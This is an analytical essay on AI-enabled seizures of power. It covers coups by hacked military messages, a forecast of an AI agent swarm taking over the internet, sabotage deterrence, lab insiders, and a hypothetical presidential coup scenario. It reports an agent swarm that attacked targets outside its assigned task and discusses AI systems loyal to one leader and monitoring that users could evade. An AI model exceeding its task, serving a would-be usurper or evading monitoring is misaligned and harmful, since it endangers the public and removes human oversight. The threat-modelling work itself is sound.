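The best theoretical case for a coup by cyberattack is that a hacker can reach all 90 commanders in the same minute. Forethought suggests that plotters could break into military communications to make their victory look inevitable. If officers came to rely on a single AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could make every copy recommend supporting the coup.

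Singh's theory also explains why hacked messages might fail. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh stressed common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A national broadcast creates common knowledge, but Twitter doesn't because it spreads information privately. An order that arrives on a commander's own screen has the same weakness, because the commander can't tell who else received or believed it. Cutting the telephones may not help either, because officers who hear nothing will probably act on what they already expected, and in an established democracy they expect each other to stay loyal.

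A single credible denial can also push s below the threshold. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh thinks the broadcast defeated it. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan addressed the country by video call on a private channel they had not yet shut down. Singh thinks the plotters had damaged their own credibility by making a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Orbach concludes more generally that nobody can monopolise information in a modern country.

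A sufficiently good cyberattack might restore that monopoly for a few hours by silencing mobile networks, satellite channels and websites at once. The plotters would have to keep one channel working for themselves. Even with such an attack, Turkey's crowds and opposition parties might still have gone into the streets. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, the classic manual on coups, Edward Luttwak wrote that plotters now gain little by seizing the radio station but that a coup still "requires guns as an aid to persuasion".

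Singh's evidence also has gaps. Seven of the eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. Orbach points to coups in which officers cared greatly about whom they obeyed, such as the 1936 revolt in Tokyo, which collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. The Strategy Bridge notes that a 1967 attempt in Ghana failed when loyal officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters had controlled the messages. If loyalty matters more than Singh allows, false messages are less useful for carrying out a coup.

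### A botnet that takes over the internet

A much larger disruption might seem to make soldiers and broadcasts unnecessary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a swarm of AI agents could be capable, within 6 to 12 months, of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers (Amodei, 2026). The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His warning followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets outside its assigned task, including the AI company Hugging Face.

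Amodei was worried about agents that escape human control and was arguing for slower AI development. The essay doesn't describe anyone using the botnet to govern, but a group that could direct such a swarm would have the same power to disrupt, so the forecast is also relevant to political control. Counted from September 2026, the forecast covers March to September 2027.

Several security specialists were unconvinced. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports three objections:

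- The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so no single method would take over all of it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called the task nearly impossible and expensive.
- An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected its machines, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this a "leash". A company can cut off the users of a commercial model, and users of an open-weight model have to pay for their own computers.
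- "Take over" could mean many things. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what it would mean in practice.

The first objection is strong against the word "entire" but weaker against the damage estimate. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. NotPetya started from one small supplier and did about $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate. Hundreds of billions would be at least 20 times as much, a large but not absurd increase for an attack on larger suppliers.

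Computing costs would restrain a criminal more than a state. The fastest run against AISI's hardest test network reportedly cost about $50. At that price, breaking into a million similar networks would cost $50 million, less than a modern fighter jet. Real networks would cost more because they have defenders, and an attacker would also have to keep its own data centres running while the internet around them failed. A large AI company or a wealthy state could still afford such an attack.

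Dhamani's question matters most for political control. A botnet on every computer in a tax office could read the files, change them or stop the office from working, but it could not make taxpayers pay or clerks come to work.

### Ruling requires people or machines on the ground

In a country of 20 million people with three police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants, a ruler whom the police refused to obey would need about 14,000 robots able to do the same job. Such a country has 60,000 officers, and if each works 40 hours a week, about 14,000 are on duty at any moment. Robots don't need shifts, so they would only have to match the number on duty. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but they could do far less than a police officer.

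This obstacle will shrink if production grows as Denain and Rivière expect. At 1.5 million robots a year, which they consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 14,000 would be less than 1 percent of a year's output. A hacker might also take over robots that the police had already bought. Government offices could be automated too. Forethought warns that leaders may replace civil servants with AI systems loyal to themselves, and such a leader would no longer have to fear strikes or refusals. An intruder could then take over whatever parts of the administration the state had automated.

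Other states would still have their armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon able to destroy another country's critical infrastructure, but the victim would keep its nuclear deterrent. Only a "strategic monopoly" would remove that too. Even a perfect attack on a nuclear-armed state's electricity grid would therefore not give the attacker control, because the victim's submarines carry their own power supply and missiles.

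A victim with nuclear weapons might use them. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A government making this threat might be bluffing, since few leaders would start a nuclear war over a blackout, but the threat becomes easier to believe as the attacker's demand approaches surrender. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also raises the possibility of a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. No state is known to have built one, but an attacker planning to silence a government would have to consider the risk.

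### Rivals may attack first

Other states can act before the leader uses its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival would start with covert sabotage, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every power knows that the others would do this, each has a reason not to seek dominance.

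The rival's choice has a simple form. Let g be the chance that the leader will gain control over the rival if left alone, s the share of that danger that sabotage would remove, D the loss from domination, and E the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage makes sense when

gsD > E.

Suppose the rival puts g at 10 percent, expects sabotage to halve it, and considers domination as bad as nuclear war. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it carries less than a 5 percent risk of nuclear war.

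Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would judge this condition to be met. AI advances gradually, so it is hard to say which step should trigger an attack, and a rival may not recognise the danger in time (a low perceived g). Owners can rebuild data centres or move their work elsewhere (a low s). The leader may retaliate with force (a high E). A reply posted under their article proposes a clearer trigger: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which would probably take months and be visible to other states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent superiority.

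Wildeford and Delaney's doubts count against sabotage as a stable system of deterrence, but they are less reassuring to an attacker that needs five or six undisturbed months. Sabotage that delays the attacker's models by eight weeks could ruin its plan, whether or not it prevents powerful AI in the long run. Stealing a model would also help the rival, because the copy would immediately eliminate the attacker's lead.

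A leader in AI could respond by protecting its data centres so well that cyberattacks no longer work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, which would make the situation much more dangerous. The leader could also use its better hackers to sabotage its rivals first. This would extend its lead without requiring a concession from anybody, so it may be the most useful thing a cyberattack can do for someone seeking control.

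### Presidents, laboratories and outsiders

The chances of success also depend on who is attacking. A head of state already has authority that a hacker would have to win. A laboratory insider, such as a chief executive, has the best access to models. An outside group has neither advantage.

| | Head of state | Laboratory insider | Outside group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Commands the forces and may declare an emergency | None over the state, a lot inside the company | None |
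| Access to the best models | By contract, order or pressure | Direct, perhaps without monitoring | Open-weight or stolen models |
| Access to the target's systems | Government agencies already run many of them | Knowledge of flaws that nobody has fixed | Whatever it can break into |
| Who would obey | Officials and soldiers, while orders look lawful | Employees, or AI systems loyal to the insider | Its own members |
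| Main obstacle | Courts, legislators and officers who refuse | A government that can arrest the insider | Turning disruption into anything more |

The head of state is the most dangerous of these actors. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leader secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the emergency to take new powers. The cyberattack only has to deceive people, because police officers and clerks go on obeying orders they think are legal.

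An insider at an AI laboratory could know more about the country's weaknesses than its government does. Companies that look for flaws in other people's software accumulate thousands of flaws that the maintainers have not yet fixed. In June 2026 an American official said that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Such tests make the systems safer once somebody fixes the flaws, but until then anyone who can read the results has a list of targets.

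#### Who decides on access

Limiting Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing was a sensible precaution, since a public release would have given attackers the same tool. It also meant that a private company decided, by its own criteria, whose networks to protect early. A country whose banks or power companies were not partners had no say in that decision and no way to appeal it.

The American government has since shown that it can overrule the company. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Later that month the White House imposed limits that cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In July the government's civilian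 cyber agency was reportedly using Mythos to check government code for bugs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). Both the company and the executive branch can therefore withhold a model from others without first getting approval from a court or legislature.

Anthropic reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, and Goldstein connect the engineers with offensive operations, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. According to a Ukrainian-language summary by Сизов (2026), *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, the Financial Times, which broke the story, relied on anonymous sources and left it unclear whether the agency was using the engineers or the model in actual hacking.

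Offensive work against foreign targets is part of the NSA's job and is not evidence of a plot. But it gives a small number of people, in one agency and one company, access to tools that almost nobody else can inspect. The outside engineers might act as a safeguard, because a president who wanted to use the tools against domestic opponents would have to deceive, persuade or remove them.

Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful models, including auditors and legislators from more than one party. For hacking tools, this conflicts with the reason for restricting access, which is that each additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse. One compromise in Forethought's analysis is to let outsiders monitor how a few people use a restricted model without having access to it themselves. This would work only if the users couldn't switch off the monitoring.

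### A hypothetical crisis

In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, the president has just lost an election and wants to stay in office. Her intelligence agency has sole use of a restricted hacking model and has spent months gaining access to the country's networks. She has 300 loyal guards in the capital. The army has 20 brigades and very few autonomous weapons.

In the first hour, the agency's AI agents shut down mobile networks and most of the internet, lock the election commission's computers and cut the capital's electricity. Every brigade commander receives an order in the army chief's name to stay in barracks and support a state of emergency. The president appears on the one television channel still working and blames foreign hackers. Meanwhile the guards drive to parliament. The software took seconds, so their 20-minute drive is the first physical delay.

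Over the next five hours the commanders try to find out what the others are doing, using old radios or sending officers by car. If the army chief is free and reaches even a few of them in person, the false order may collapse, and the president will probably be under arrest by the next evening. If she has detained the army chief, or the chief hesitates, many commanders may wait. Hacking matters most here, because the confusion gives the guards more time.

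If the army waits, the blackout becomes the president's problem by the third day. Hospital generators are running out of fuel, and the companies that deliver it can't take orders or payments without telephones. She can restore the networks, which lets her opponents organise, or keep them down and have soldiers deliver fuel by lorry. The 300 guards are also tired. Working in three shifts, they can keep 100 people on duty, which is enough to guard parliament, the broadcaster and the palace but not to control a city full of protesters, so from now on she needs the police.

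In the second week, the election's winner forms a government in another city. Foreign agencies compare traces of the attack and announce that it came from inside the country. They may be wrong about some details, and the president denies everything, but officers who supported her because they believed the attack was foreign now have a reason to reconsider. Foreign banks freeze the government's accounts.

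At the end of the first month, the president has to pay 60,000 police officers and a larger number of soldiers and officials. AI agents could run the payroll if the records are intact, but they can't provide the money. Customs officers at the ports have to collect it, and some have stopped coming to work. She could replace them, but each new group would need several weeks' training.

By the second month, nearly everything she needs depends on factories, ships or training schools. She tries to buy security robots abroad, but the maker has a waiting list and its government refuses an export licence. If the first night's attack damaged large transformers, parts of the capital may be without reliable power for a year or more. New police recruits will not be ready for months.

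By the third month, the hacking model is losing its value. Engineers have removed the agency's software from the army's network, commanders confirm important orders face to face, and her opponents use open-weight models to search their own systems. Many rulers who refused to leave have stayed in office that long, and she may have too. If so, it is because enough of the police and army have decided to obey her, for pay, out of fear or because they think she will win.

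A highly automated army would make the first day of a coup much easier for its leader. If hackers could seize 2,000 armed vehicles that night, she would not have to persuade the brigade commanders, and the police might submit without a fight. But the vehicles would need charging within hours and repairs within weeks, so she would then depend on the mechanics unless robots had already replaced them.
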